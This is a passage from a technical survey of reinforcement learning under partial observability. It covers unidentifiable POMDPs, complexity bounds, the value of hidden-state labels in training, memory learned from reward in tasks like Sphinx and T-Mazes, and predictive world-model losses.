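One might hope that a cleverer method could split the groups. Shaw and colleagues show that none can do so in general, by giving a change of coordinates that turns the float environment into a different valid POMDP with the same Hankel matrix. Reset, sense and all the observation probabilities stay as they were, and only the float transitions change. With two states of the variant renumbered for easier comparison, they are:

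| Float from | Original: to left, middle, far | Variant: to left, middle, far |
|---|---|---|
| left | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.526, 0.074 |
| middle | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.475, 0.126, 0.399 |
| far | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.526, 0.474 |

In both environments, the chance that sense shows 1 is 0.4 one float after a reset, 0.41 after two floats and 0.314 after three. The probabilities also match for every other sequence of actions, so an agent could never learn which environment it was in, however long it experimented.

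The variant's middle state behaves like a 95:5 mixture of the original's middle and far states. This works because the agent in the original environment can't become arbitrarily certain that it is in the middle state. Any float leaves at least a fifth as much probability on far as on middle, and the variant requires only about a nineteenth, so it can express every belief the agent will form. A 96:4 or 97:3 mixture would work equally well, so a continuous range of POMDPs can produce the same data.

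The two environments differ in more than the names of their states. After the agent resets, floats, senses and sees a 0, the correct probability that it is in the far state is 0.167 in the original environment and 0.123 in the variant. Both beliefs lead to identical predictions.

### When the true states matter

An agent that only needs to maximize reward can ignore this problem if it observes the reward. A policy chooses actions based on the history, so its expected return depends only on how likely each sequence of observations and rewards is under each sequence of actions. If all of these probabilities are the same in two POMDPs, every policy has the same expected return in both, and a policy that is optimal for one is optimal for the other. A PSR that includes rewards among its observations therefore retains everything needed for optimal control, which makes it an information state in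 the sense used earlier.

Observed rewards can also remove the ambiguity. In their planning experiments, Shaw and colleagues add a reward of 1 for acting in the state next to the left end. With three states, this is the middle state, and the reward distinguishes it from the others, so no states remain aliased.

Their experiments support the argument. On Tiger, a small T-shaped maze and the float environment, a planner earned roughly the same reward whether it used the true POMDP, a learned PSR or a POMDP recovered by their method. Expectation-maximisation, an older technique that repeatedly adjusts a guessed model to fit the data better, consistently settled on models that predicted future observations correctly but had the wrong transition and observation probabilities.

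The true states start to matter when the goal changes. Shaw and colleagues tested this in two hallway environments, where the agent had to drive the system into a middle state with ambiguous observations. They compared rewarding the observations typical of the middle state with rewarding the state itself, which they identified in the recovered model from each state's observation probabilities.

In one hallway, the middle state had a distinctive combination of observations, and rewarding observations worked well. Rewarding the state did worse when data were scarce, because the estimated transitions were slow to converge. In the other hallway, being in the middle produced the same mixture of observations as being completely uncertain of one's position. The planner rewarded for observations could not distinguish the two, so it took needless reset actions. The planner rewarded for the state behaved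 correctly once the transition estimates began to converge.

The expected value of any reward that depends on the hidden state is linear in the belief, and so also in the PSR's coordinates. After experiencing a new reward of this kind for a while, an agent using a PSR could in principle fit the weights without relearning the dynamics. But it can't follow an instruction such as "stay in the middle state" before it has received any such reward, because nothing in its coordinates corresponds to the words.

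The same gap arises when a person wants to read the agent's belief. If they ask how likely the far state is, the observations are consistent with both 0.167 and 0.123. A planner can use a PSR directly for any goal expressed in observations, but planning for a goal that refers to aliased states requires information from outside the data.

Shaw and colleagues also note that their method only works for environments with few states. The Hankel matrix needs histories and tests long enough to tell the states apart, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. With three actions and two observations, there are about 60 million sequences of ten steps. Histories of four steps and tests of three were too short even for a T-shaped maze with 14 states.

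### Why the worst case is so hard

Other methods avoid such large tables, but every method needs many episodes or a lot of computing time on some problems. The agent uses episodes to learn about the environment and computing time to turn what it has learned into a policy.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning under partial observability is PSPACE-hard, even with a complete model. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) note in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* that this holds even if the observations are deterministic and the dynamics never change. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) report in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* that later researchers proved it is also PSPACE-hard to find a policy within a fixed margin of the best return. Under standard assumptions, some optimal policies have no description of manageable length.

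An agent that has to learn the model may also need a very large number of attempts, however much computing power it has. For example, suppose a lock has four buttons and a combination of ten presses. The display stays blank, and a reward arrives at the end only if every press was right. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and each failure rules out only one, so the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the combination. Jin and colleagues proved in 2020 that the number of attempts needed to learn an unknown POMDP can likewise grow exponentially with the length of the episode, according to *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (Efroni, Jin and colleagues, 2022).

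### When recent steps determine the state

Efroni and colleagues asked whether learning becomes easier if the agent never needs a long memory. They studied problems in which the last L steps of actions and observations always determine the hidden state, though the agent doesn't know how. For example, a few consecutive camera images show how fast a robot is moving, but a single image doesn't.

Learning takes a manageable number of samples when one observation is enough to identify the hidden state. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes algorithms for this case, including HOMER, which needs a number of samples polynomial in the number of hidden states, the number of actions and the length of the episode. These algorithms require different hidden states to produce distinguishable observations.

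For larger L, Efroni and colleagues prove that some problems require on the order of Aᴸ/ε² episodes, where A is the number of actions and ε is the acceptable loss in return. The lock is an example with L = 10. Its hidden state is whether every press so far has been right, and someone who knew the combination could work that out from the last ten presses. With four actions, the factor Aᴸ alone is about a million.

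They also give algorithms that come close to this limit. The simplest treats each possible sequence of the last L steps as a state in an ordinary MDP. Its complexity grows with (OA)ᴸ, where O is the number of possible observations, so it is useless for camera images, where O is enormous. A second algorithm learns a value function from a given set of candidates. Its complexity grows with the number of hidden states, the logarithm of the number of candidates, and Aᴸ, but not with O.

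If the agent can see the lock's hidden state during training, it learns after each press whether it is still on track. It can find each button in turn in at most four attempts, so 40 attempts are enough for the whole combination.

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, prove a general result of this kind. They assume that the first observation determines the first hidden state, and that the previous hidden state, the last action and the new observation always determine the new one. This is equivalent to assuming that the whole history determines the state, so the result covers every problem in which the last L steps determine the state, even if L is large and unknown.

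The algorithm learns a good policy for the fully visible problem with standard methods, and it records which new state follows each combination of old state, action and observation. Once deployed, the agent works out the first state from the first observation, then uses the record to update it at each step. The record has at most one entry for each combination, so its size doesn't depend on L. Both the number of episodes and the computing time are polynomial.

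Without the condition on histories, hidden-state labels help with the number of training episodes needed but not with the computation. Cai and colleagues cite work showing that polynomially many episodes are enough for any finite POMDP if the agent sees the hidden states at the end of each training episode. But the agent still has to plan with what it has learned, so *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) describes the worst case as being as hard as planning with a known model.

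### When every observation is informative

Recent steps rarely determine the state exactly. Golowich and colleagues use a condition called observability, which allows uncertainty but requires every observation to carry some information. Take two beliefs b and b′, and let Ob and Ob′ be the probabilities of the next observation under each. A POMDP is γ-observable if

‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁

for every pair of beliefs, where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. Beliefs that differ a lot must lead to noticeably different observations. A sensor that reports the true state half the time, and a random state otherwise, has γ = 1/2. The condition places no restrictions on how the states change.

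Golowich and colleagues prove that an agent in such an environment quickly forgets its starting belief. If two agents start with different beliefs and then see the same observations, the expected difference between their beliefs shrinks at least as fast as (1 − γ⁴)ᵗ over t steps, up to a factor equal to the number of states. The agent can therefore base its actions on a window of recent steps with little loss in performance. The required window length grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, and planning over all possible windows takes quasi-polynomial time.

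A quasi-polynomial function, such as n^(log n), grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. For n = 100, n³ is a million, n^(log₂ n) is about 2 × 10¹³, and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

*Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) extends the result from planning to learning without hidden-state labels. Its algorithm treats windows of recent actions and observations as the states of an MDP and estimates the transitions between them. Exploration is the difficult part, because the agent can't check which hidden states it has visited.

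Their solution uses the distributions of observations that different policies produce. The agent finds a small set of policies whose distributions can be combined, with weights between −2 and 2, to give the distribution of any other policy. Under observability, the same weights also combine the underlying distributions of hidden states. So if some policy often reaches a certain state, at least one policy in the set must also reach it reasonably often. By mixing these policies, the agent explores every state that it can reach with more than a tiny probability. The agent learns to act well even though, as Golowich and colleagues note, the observation probabilities of the hidden states generally remain unidentifiable.

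### Is there a faster algorithm?

Observable POMDPs almost certainly can't be learned in polynomial time, with or without labels. Golowich and colleagues show that even planning in them can't be done in polynomial time if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This widely held conjecture implies that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. The limit also applies to learning because an agent that can learn a POMDP can plan in a known one by simulating it.

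Some algorithms can learn without hidden-state labels from only polynomially many episodes, under conditions somewhat weaker than observability, but they rely on a planning step that nobody knows how to compute efficiently. In 2022, Golowich and colleagues left open whether one algorithm could use polynomially many episodes and also run in quasi-polynomial time. Cai and colleagues achieved this in 2024, but with the hidden states visible during training. The question still appears to be open for learning without labels.

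| Kind of problem | Hidden states never visible | Hidden states visible in training |
|---|---|---|
| Any finite POMDP | episodes can grow exponentially with episode length | polynomial episodes, but time as hard as planning |
| Last L steps determine the state | on the order of Aᴸ episodes in the worst case | polynomial episodes and time |
| γ-observable, with γ fixed | quasi-polynomial episodes and time | polynomial episodes, quasi-polynomial time |

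### Worst cases and ordinary tasks

Sphinx fits none of the special classes in the table. Before the agent asks, no history, however long, determines the right box. Sphinx isn't observable either, because while the agent walks, the screen looks the same whichever of the three boxes is right, which makes γ zero. Observability rules out any task in which the agent has to remember a clue that later observations don't repeat.

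Dobson and colleagues give a weaker condition that does cover Sphinx. They call a POMDP ρ-decodable if someone who sees only the current observation can guess the hidden state correctly with probability at least ρ, whatever that state is. This differs from requiring that recent steps determine the state with certainty. Each screen in Sphinx is compatible with at most three hidden states, so guessing among them at random gives ρ = 1/3. For any fixed ρ, planning with a known model takes quasi-polynomial time, even though the belief may depend on the entire history.

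Their planner treats some unidentified guesses as revealing the true state. It stores the last L steps and a probability distribution over how long ago the latest revelation occurred. For an episode of H steps and an acceptable loss of ε, L is (2/ρ) ln(4H²/ε), capped at H. For a 50-step game of Sphinx with ε = 0.1, the formula gives 70 steps before the cap, so the guarantee doesn't reduce the planner's memory below the whole game, even though a person can solve the task immediately.

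The guarantees for observable problems are just as loose at ordinary sizes. For the sensor that is right half the time in an environment with 100 states, the bound (1 − γ⁴)ᵗ guarantees only that the starting belief's influence halves about every 11 steps, and that the expected difference falls below 0.1 after about 107 steps. But if the state isn't moving, two matching reports in a row make the agent 99% sure what the state is.

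The lower bounds also need careful interpretation, because each one shows only that some problem in a class is hard. Golowich and colleagues observe that in the simpler constructions of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, which establish a weaker form of hardness, the agent receives no observations of the hidden state. Few practical tasks give the agent so little information. At the opposite extreme, Efroni and colleagues mention the common practice of giving an agent its last few video frames, which has been enough for many Atari games.

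The lock example shows that hidden-state labels can cut the number of attempts from a million to 40, but it doesn't show how much they will help on another task. Labels help on the lock because they give the agent feedback after every press. A small reward for each correct press would do the same without labels.

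## Learning memory from reward alone

The simplest way to give an agent a memory is to build a recurrent network or a transformer into its policy and train the whole policy to earn reward. This objective has no term for hidden states, but the network may still come to represent part of the belief, because an agent can't act optimally unless its memory distinguishes beliefs that require different actions.

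### How a late reward trains an early memory

Suppose an agent in Sphinx asks, sees a 2, walks for ten steps and opens box 2. The reward arrives at the end but depends on the number the network stored ten steps earlier. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make an episode's actions more likely if the return was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower. To make the agent open box 2 more often after seeing a 2, training has to adjust both the layers that write the number to memory and the layers that read it.

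In a recurrent network, the signal for the writing layers passes back through every step of the walk. Let m₀ be the memory vector just after the answer, m₁₀ the vector when the agent opens the box, and π the probability that the policy gives to opening box 2. The chain rule gives

∂log π/∂m₀ = ∂log π/∂m₁₀ · ∂m₁₀/∂m₉ · … · ∂m₁/∂m₀

If each step shrinks the signal by a tenth, about 35% of it remains after ten steps and 0.003% after a hundred. The gates in an LSTM or GRU reduce this decay, and attention in a transformer carries the signal directly back to the frame that showed the number.

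Researchers often cut this chain after a fixed number of steps to save computation. Wang and colleagues list a limit of 16 steps for their recurrent PPO agent in Sphinx. A direct walk from the sphinx to any box fits roughly within that limit. If the agent wanders for forty steps before reaching a box, no gradient from the reward reaches the moment of the answer.

The agent also has to discover that visiting the sphinx was worthwhile. This is a credit assignment problem, and a perfect memory doesn't solve it. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) treats memory and credit assignment as separate abilities. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) summarises the 2023 paper as finding that transformers are effective at remembering but can't correctly credit past actions.

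### The case for reward alone

For years, researchers reported that more specialised methods beat recurrent baselines. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, traced much of this weakness to poor implementation. They compared a carefully tuned recurrent agent with six specialised methods on 21 environments. Their agent learned from less data and reached a higher final return on 18 of them.

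Their changes were modest. They gave the policy and the value function separate recurrent networks, because sharing one produced larger gradients and hindered learning. Feeding the agent its previous rewards raised the return by up to 30%. The choice of learning algorithm and the length of the training sequences also mattered. Researchers therefore have to rule out a badly tuned baseline before concluding that reward alone can't train a memory.

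In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained five kinds of recurrent network, including the LSTM and GRU, to estimate the value of each action from the history. During training, they repeatedly estimated the mutual information between the network's memory vector and the true belief, which they computed separately and did not use in the training objective.

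One environment is a T-Maze, a long corridor ending in a junction. The first observation indicates whether the treasure lies up or down, and the agent has to remember this until it reaches the junction. The other, Mountain Hike, gives the agent only a noisy reading of its altitude as it looks for the summit. In a harder version, the agent also doesn't know which way it is facing. Networks with more information about the belief tended to get more reward in every environment.

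| Environment | Linear correlation with return | Rank correlation with return |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-Maze, length 50, 30% random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.62 |

In the shorter T-Maze, no network with less than 5 bits of information reached the maximum return. A network could hold at most log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits, for 51 positions and two layouts, and the best networks held about 6.5. Only one bit encodes the treasure's location. The rest encode the agent's position, which the network needs to estimate values because discounting makes a distant treasure worth less. A network could therefore hold 5 bits without retaining the clue to the treasure's location.

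In a further experiment, Lambrechts and colleagues added one or four variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward. The agent observed these variables with noise. During training, the GRU's memory gained information about the original variables and lost information about the irrelevant ones. Both trends continued long after the agent had found the optimal policy. With four irrelevant variables, the memory still held more information about them than about the task, because there was much more of it to hold.

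These correlations could partly reflect behaviour. An agent that keeps hitting the same wall has little to be uncertain about, so its memory can share little information with its beliefs. But the shared information also rose when Lambrechts and colleagues tested the networks on histories from a fully random policy, which doesn't change during training. This is good evidence that reward improved the memory itself. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023), which studies how animals predict reward, likewise reports belief-like representations in a recurrent network that learned to estimate value.

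The study averaged only four training runs per estimate, and its T-Maze made learning easier in two ways. The agent received its clue at the first step, without having to search for it. Lambrechts and colleagues also made exploratory moves go right, towards the junction, half the time, to set the exploration problem aside. Their results show that reward can shape a belief once the agent regularly sees the clue and reaches the place where the clue matters.

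### What newer memory tests show

A network seems to need little training just to retain a clue. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) froze the recurrent part of their agents at its random initial values and trained only the layers around it. In a test with a single clue at the start, a frozen GRU succeeded every time at delays of up to 128 steps, the same as a trained one. A frozen linear recurrent unit (LRU), a simpler design, managed 256 steps, compared with 512 when trained.

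On 18 tasks from the POPGym memory benchmark, the frozen LRU scored 0.464 and the trained one 0.458, while the frozen GRU kept 89% of the trained GRU's return. Also freezing the layers that mix the memory's contents clearly reduced the scores, from 0.464 to 0.392 for the LRU. On these tasks, most of the benefit of training on reward apparently came from learning to read a memory that random weights had already filled.

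In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), a probe on an untrained recurrent cell identified the clue with a score of 0.94 to 1.00. Finding a clue in a trained network therefore shows little about what training contributed, unless the probe does worse on an untrained network. Lambrechts and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting how the information changed during training.

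Other tasks require the agent to change what it remembers. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a chain of T-Mazes in which each corridor gives a new clue that replaces the last. An LSTM trained with PPO succeeded in at least 98% of episodes in 14 of 16 settings. A transformer stayed close to chance even with one corridor. In a simple grid task with frequent rewards, the transformer succeeded every time and the LSTM only 52% of the time. Shchendrigin and colleagues suspect that the transformer did poorly in the mazes because reward was sparse, rather than because it lacked memory. When the grid held three coloured cubes that could teleport, so that the agent had to keep revising its map, every agent scored zero.

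Counting is also hard to learn from reward. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) gave agents a stream of 0s and 1s. The agents chose about half the symbols, and the rest were random. In the parity task, the agent earned a reward only if the final number of 1s was even. A GRU trained on the correct answers tracked the parity perfectly. Trained on reward alone, the same network reached 66% of the best possible return with A2C, an older policy-gradient method, and about 80% with PPO, while random play reached 67%. A probe found no trace of the parity after A2C and only a partial trace after PPO.

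Remembering the count increases the agent's reward only if the agent uses it later. If its later choices ignore the count, a single random symbol makes odd and even equally likely, so nothing the agent did earlier affects its expected reward. When Allchin added a reward at each step based on the optimal value of the true state, the same network learned the parity much better, which suggests that credit assignment is the bottleneck.

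Allchin then tested 153 new tasks. In 103 of them, no symbol merged two states into one, so the agent could never safely forget the past. The probe showed that agents failed to learn the state adequately in 86 of these 103 tasks, compared with 20 of the other 50. In all these tasks, the history fully determines the hidden state, so they test memory and computation but not the weighing of uncertain evidence.

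Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, found another sign of poor credit assignment. They built a fully visible and a partially visible version of each game. In the visible version, the latest frame contains everything that matters. Yet they found that the influence of past frames on the agent's value estimate was spread across the whole episode, for every kind of memory they tested. Unusual but irrelevant frames could therefore disturb the agent's choices much later.

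### Why asking doesn't pay at first

In all these tests, the agent receives its clues without having to pay for them. Sphinx adds a penalty for asking, and this creates a trap. Let c be the penalty and p the probability that an agent which has asked goes on to open the box the sphinx named. Ignoring discounting, asking gives an expected return of p − c and guessing gives 1/3. Asking therefore pays only if

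p > 1/3 + c

With c = 0.2, the agent must already follow the advice at least 53% of the time for asking to be worthwhile. An untrained agent follows it about a third of the time, so each question reduces its expected return by 0.2. The agent therefore learns from reward to stop asking, and once it stops, it can't learn what the answers mean. Wang and colleagues credit this account of the problem to Liu and colleagues (2021).

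A simplified model shows how the two kinds of learning compete. Let q be the proportion of episodes in which the agent asks. Its expected return is

J = q(p − c) + (1 − q)/3

The slopes of J are

∂J/∂q = p − 1/3 − c and ∂J/∂p = q

The pressure to ask is negative until p passes the break-even point, and the pressure to use the advice is only as strong as the agent's habit of asking. Suppose that the agent follows these slopes, starting from p = 1/3 and q = q₀, and that it improves its use of the advice k times as readily as it changes its habit of asking. Solving the equations shows that it escapes the trap only if

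q₀√k > c

An agent that starts by asking half the time needs k above 0.04 when the penalty c is 0.1, above 0.16 when c is 0.2, and above 0.36 when c is 0.3. With no penalty, any positive k is enough. A real network adjusts thousands of weights, so these thresholds aren't predictions, but they show why a modest rise in the penalty can cause learning to fail.

For this test, Wang and colleagues trained several kinds of agent at four penalties, with five runs each. Their recurrent PPO agent learned from reward alone. A sequential variational autoencoder also learned to predict future observations and rewards. Two asymmetric actor-critic methods let the value function use the hidden state during training, and Believer learned to predict that state.

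| Penalty for asking | Break-even value of p | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | All methods tested came close to the optimum |
| 0.1 | 43% | Most methods apparently learned to ask |
| 0.2 | 53% | Believer came close to the optimum and the unbiased asymmetric method made some progress; recurrent PPO, the autoencoder and the original asymmetric method did no better than guessing |
| 0.3 | 63% | Only Believer learned to ask and use the answer |

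The result for the 0.1 penalty is the least certain, because Wang and colleagues say only that most approaches learn to seek information when the penalty is low.

Recurrent PPO learned to remember the answer and walk to the right box when asking had no penalty, but failed when the penalty was 0.2. Limited memory can't explain the failure, because the walk was equally long and the answer equally hard to remember in both cases. The penalty changed which behaviour earned more reward early in training.

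Language-model agents can fail in a similar way. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to question a simulated patient and choose a diagnosis, rewarding only the final answer. The model's score rose from 41 to 61, but it came to rely less on the patient's replies. Replacing every reply with "Unknown" lowered its score by 10.75 points before training and by only 5.5 points afterward.

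Zou and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an agent's ability to use answers limits how much it can improve at choosing questions. Poor questions in turn limit how much it can learn about using answers. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) describes a related trap, a set of beliefs that the agent never escapes and in which it makes, on average, no further progress towards the truth.

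### If the history is enough, why does the hidden state help?

A deployed agent never sees the hidden state and can act optimally on its history alone. Baisero, in *Role of State in Partially Observable RL*, asks why training with the state should then help at all, and offers four possible answers:

- The state adds information that the history lacks.
- The state presents information already in the history in a form that is easier to use.
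- Value estimates that depend on the state vary more, which may encourage exploration.
- A network learns to represent the state sooner than the history, which improves its value estimates, then its policy, and then the data it collects.

The last explanation reverses a vicious circle in ordinary training, where a poor representation of the history leads to poor value estimates, a poor policy and uninformative data. To tell the explanations apart, Baisero proposes giving the value function only part of the state, or replacing the state with random noise of the same variance. If noise helped as much as the state, the benefit would come from exploration. Baisero has preliminary results from HeavenHell, a small maze with two exits and an oracle, but doesn't yet choose among the four explanations.

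The theory guarantees that a good policy exists, but not that an agent trained on reward alone will learn it. In Sphinx, a state label gives feedback as soon as the number appears, whereas reward gives none until the agent opens a box.

Believer's policy still incurs the penalty and gets no bonus for asking, but it starts with a memory that already distinguishes the three answers, so it only has to learn which box to walk to. In the simplified model, this amounts to a larger k.

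### Would better exploration or more computing power be enough?

In Sphinx, the trap is largely an exploration problem, which the designer could address in two ways without hidden-state labels. One is to add a bonus b for asking, which lowers the break-even point to 1/3 + c − b. A bonus equal to the penalty c turns the game into the free version, which every method solved. The other is to waive the penalty at first and restore it once the agent follows the advice. Asking would then remain worthwhile even at a penalty of 0.3, since 1 − 0.3 is well above 1/3.

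Both require someone to know which action gathers useful information. A general bonus for new observations avoids this, but it can also reward the agent for watching noise. A small bonus for random behaviour is not enough either, since recurrent PPO already had one in the Sphinx experiments. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* tested whether a bonus for novelty within an episode improves what the memory encodes. The bonus improved behaviour in some cases, but the hidden state was no easier to recover with probes. This is weak evidence because there were only two runs per condition, but it fits the idea that exploration helps mainly by changing the data.

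Zou and colleagues had some success with a more targeted signal, which shifted credit within each episode from questions that brought no new evidence to those that did. On one preference-learning task, this raised a Qwen model's score from 18 to 32 and a Llama model's from 11 to 73. When they also rewarded moves towards the correct belief, the scores rose to 80 and 78, but this second signal uses the correct answer, which is a hidden-state label.

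More computing power helps only sometimes. When Allchin gave A2C five times its original training budget, its return on a task that required counting in threes rose from 51% to 95% of the optimum, and the probe detected the state. On parity, its return stayed at the level of random play. Switching to PPO helped more than extra training did. Zou and colleagues found that algorithms that sample many attempts at the same problem could still get stuck, so extra attempts alone may not be enough.

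Exploration and computing power work better together. If an agent keeps asking in 1% of episodes, even when asking lowers its short-term reward, it continues to see answers and can eventually learn to use them, though it needs roughly a hundred times as many episodes as if it always asked. The Sphinx experiments don't show how long recurrent PPO would take under such a rule. For a single question, the wait may be acceptable. If the information were useful only after three separate steps that each lowered short-term reward, and the agent tried each step independently 1% of the time, it would see the full sequence about once in a million episodes.

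## Learning by predicting future observations

An agent receives an observation at every step, even when rewards are rare. It can predict each observation and learn from the difference between its prediction and what it then sees, without any hidden-state labels.

### Why prediction should be enough

The case for this approach has three premises:

- The belief determines the probability of every future. Once the belief and a sequence of planned actions are fixed, so is the probability of each sequence of observations.
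- Suppose a network predicts every future under every action as well as the whole history allows. It must then represent two histories differently whenever they lead to different predictions. If it represented them identically, its predictions would be the same for both, and wrong for at least one.
- If rewards count as observations, two histories that call for different actions must lead to different predictions. Otherwise every plan would have the same expected return after both, and the same action would be best.

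The network's representation therefore keeps everything in the belief that matters for choosing actions, though it may still merge states that no observation or reward distinguishes.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) gives a matching definition for sequences of tokens, such as words. A summary bₜ of the sequence so far is a belief state if

E[f(future) | bₜ] = E[f(future) | whole sequence so far]

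for every bounded function f of the future tokens. The important word is "every". A summary that is good only for guessing the next token satisfies the equation for some functions and fails for others.

One-step predictions might therefore seem too short-sighted to train a belief. But by the chain rule of probability,

P(oₜ₊₁, …, oₜ₊ₖ | hₜ, actions) = P(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) · … · P(oₜ₊ₖ | hₜ₊ₖ₋₁, aₜ₊ₖ₋₁)

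so a network that always predicts the next observation perfectly also gives the right probability for any longer sequence. In Sphinx, a recurrent network of this kind therefore has to remember the answer throughout the walk, while a transformer can look it up when the agent reaches a box.

Real training falls short of these ideal conditions. The data contain only futures the agent has experienced, so if the agent never opens a box after asking, no prediction depends on the answer. The loss is an average, so a mistake made once in forty steps adds little to it. The memory is limited, and training fills it with whatever lowers the loss most. Researchers also often train on short segments of an episode, which doesn't train the network to remember anything that matters only after the segment ends.

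### Generating frames and recognising them

Guo and colleagues (2018) compared three ways of training a GRU on observations and actions. The simplest is one-step frame prediction, in which a decoder network generates the next image from the GRU's output and the next action. The decoder produces only one image, so when several are possible, it learns to produce their mean.

Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) trains a classifier to recognise the future instead of generating it. The classifier receives the current representation and an image, which is either what the agent saw k steps later or a random frame from the training batch. It then estimates the probability f that the image is the real one. If real and random frames are equally common, the best possible classifier satisfies

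f / (1 − f) = P(o | h) / P(o)

where P(o | h) is the probability of observing o after k steps given the history, and P(o) is how common o is overall. A representation that supports this classifier for every image therefore determines the full distribution over observations k steps ahead, not just the mean.

Plain CPC doesn't receive the agent's future actions as input, so its predictions average over the actions the agent is likely to take. The action-conditioned form, CPC|Action, starts a second GRU from the current representation and feeds it the actions that the agent took over the next k steps. The classifier then uses this second GRU's output to classify the image. Each prediction about an image from a sequence of actions resembles a test in a predictive state representation.

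Contrastive training is weak when the classifier can use shortcuts. One step ahead, the true frame looks much like the current one, while a random frame probably comes from somewhere else. The classifier can often tell the two apart by the colour of a wall, without encoding where the agent is. Thirty steps ahead, the agent may be around a corner, so the classifier needs to infer its position.

### What the predictors remembered

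Guo and colleagues tested these methods in DeepMind Lab, a collection of first-person 3D environments. The fixed environment is a room whose objects are in the same places in every episode. The room and maze environments place objects at random in each episode, and the terrain environment is a hilly landscape. The agent acted at random, repeating each action one to five times. Probes on the frozen representations then estimated the agent's position and orientation, given where it had started. The table shows the probes' average losses over two training runs, where lower is better.

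| Environment | Frame prediction | CPC, 1 step | CPC, 30 steps | CPC\|Action, 1 step | CPC\|Action, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| room | 0.52 | 2.01 | 0.48 | 2.27 | 0.69 |
| maze | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| terrain | 1.83 | 3.39 | 2.28 | 3.35 | 1.59 |

When predictions were conditioned on actions, predicting up to 30 steps ahead clearly beat predicting one step ahead in all four environments. Without action conditioning, the longer horizon made almost no difference in the fixed room. Frame prediction did well with a horizon of one step, probably because it has to get every detail of the image right and can't rely on shortcuts. In the visually complex terrain, CPC|Action with the long horizon did best.

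The representations also captured uncertainty. In an environment with two identical hallways, the probe split its estimate between them until the agent could see out of the exit, then identified the correct one. In a simple grid world, the set of possible positions shrank as the agent's moves ruled some out, and fell to three neighbouring cells when the agent saw a wall.

In the room and maze environments, however, none of the methods learned much about where the objects were. Guo and colleagues suspected this was because the objects had too little effect on what the agent saw. To test this, they built two versions of a small room. In one, the objects did nothing, while in the other, touching an object teleported the agent back to its starting position, which abruptly changed its view.

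Having the objects teleport the agent lowered the probe's loss on object positions from 0.148 to 0.108 for frame prediction, from 0.168 to 0.137 for CPC and from 0.164 to 0.086 for CPC|Action. When the objects did nothing, the representation no longer contained their positions once the agent turned away. When they teleported the agent, it retained this information and also narrowed down where an unseen object could be by excluding places the agent had already looked.

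A perfect predictor would have remembered the objects in both versions, because the agent would see them again on turning back. These networks remembered an object only if it had a large effect on later images. But an agent needs to remember whatever has a large effect on reward, even if it is barely visible. Guo and colleagues didn't train an agent to act on these representations, so their study doesn't show whether learning them by prediction improves decisions.

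### Deriving the loss of a world model

A world model is a learned model that predicts future observations or rewards, or compact codes for them. Many world models represent observations as generated by hidden random variables, called latents. The network learns what these latents represent, and they need not correspond to the environment's hidden state.

Let o be all the observations in an episode and e all the latents, with the actions taken as given. Training should make the observed data probable, but computing p(o) directly would require summing over every possible e. A second network, the encoder, therefore learns a distribution q(e | o) that approximates the true posterior p(e | o). For any e, p(o) = p(o, e) / p(e | o). Taking logarithms, adding and subtracting log q(e | o), and averaging over samples from q gives

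log p(o) = E_q[log p(o, e) − log q(e | o)] + E_q[log q(e | o) − log p(e | o)]

The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the encoder's distribution differs from the true posterior. It is never negative, so the first average never exceeds log p(o) and is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Training maximises this bound, which can be estimated from samples.

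### The recurrent state-space model

The best-known model of this kind is the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019 and later used in an agent called Dreamer. Lambrechts, Bolland and colleagues (2026), in *Reinformed Dreamer*, write it out step by step. In slightly simplified notation, with mₜ for the memory vector:

1. The encoder looks at the new observation and samples a latent eₜ from q(eₜ | mₜ, oₜ).
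2. A recurrent network updates the memory: mₜ₊₁ = u(mₜ, eₜ, aₜ).
3. Before the next observation arrives, a network called the prior predicts the next latent with a distribution p(eₜ₊₁ | mₜ₊₁).
4. Decoders predict the reward and the next observation from mₜ₊₁ and eₜ₊₁.

Substituting these steps into the bound and leaving out the reward gives

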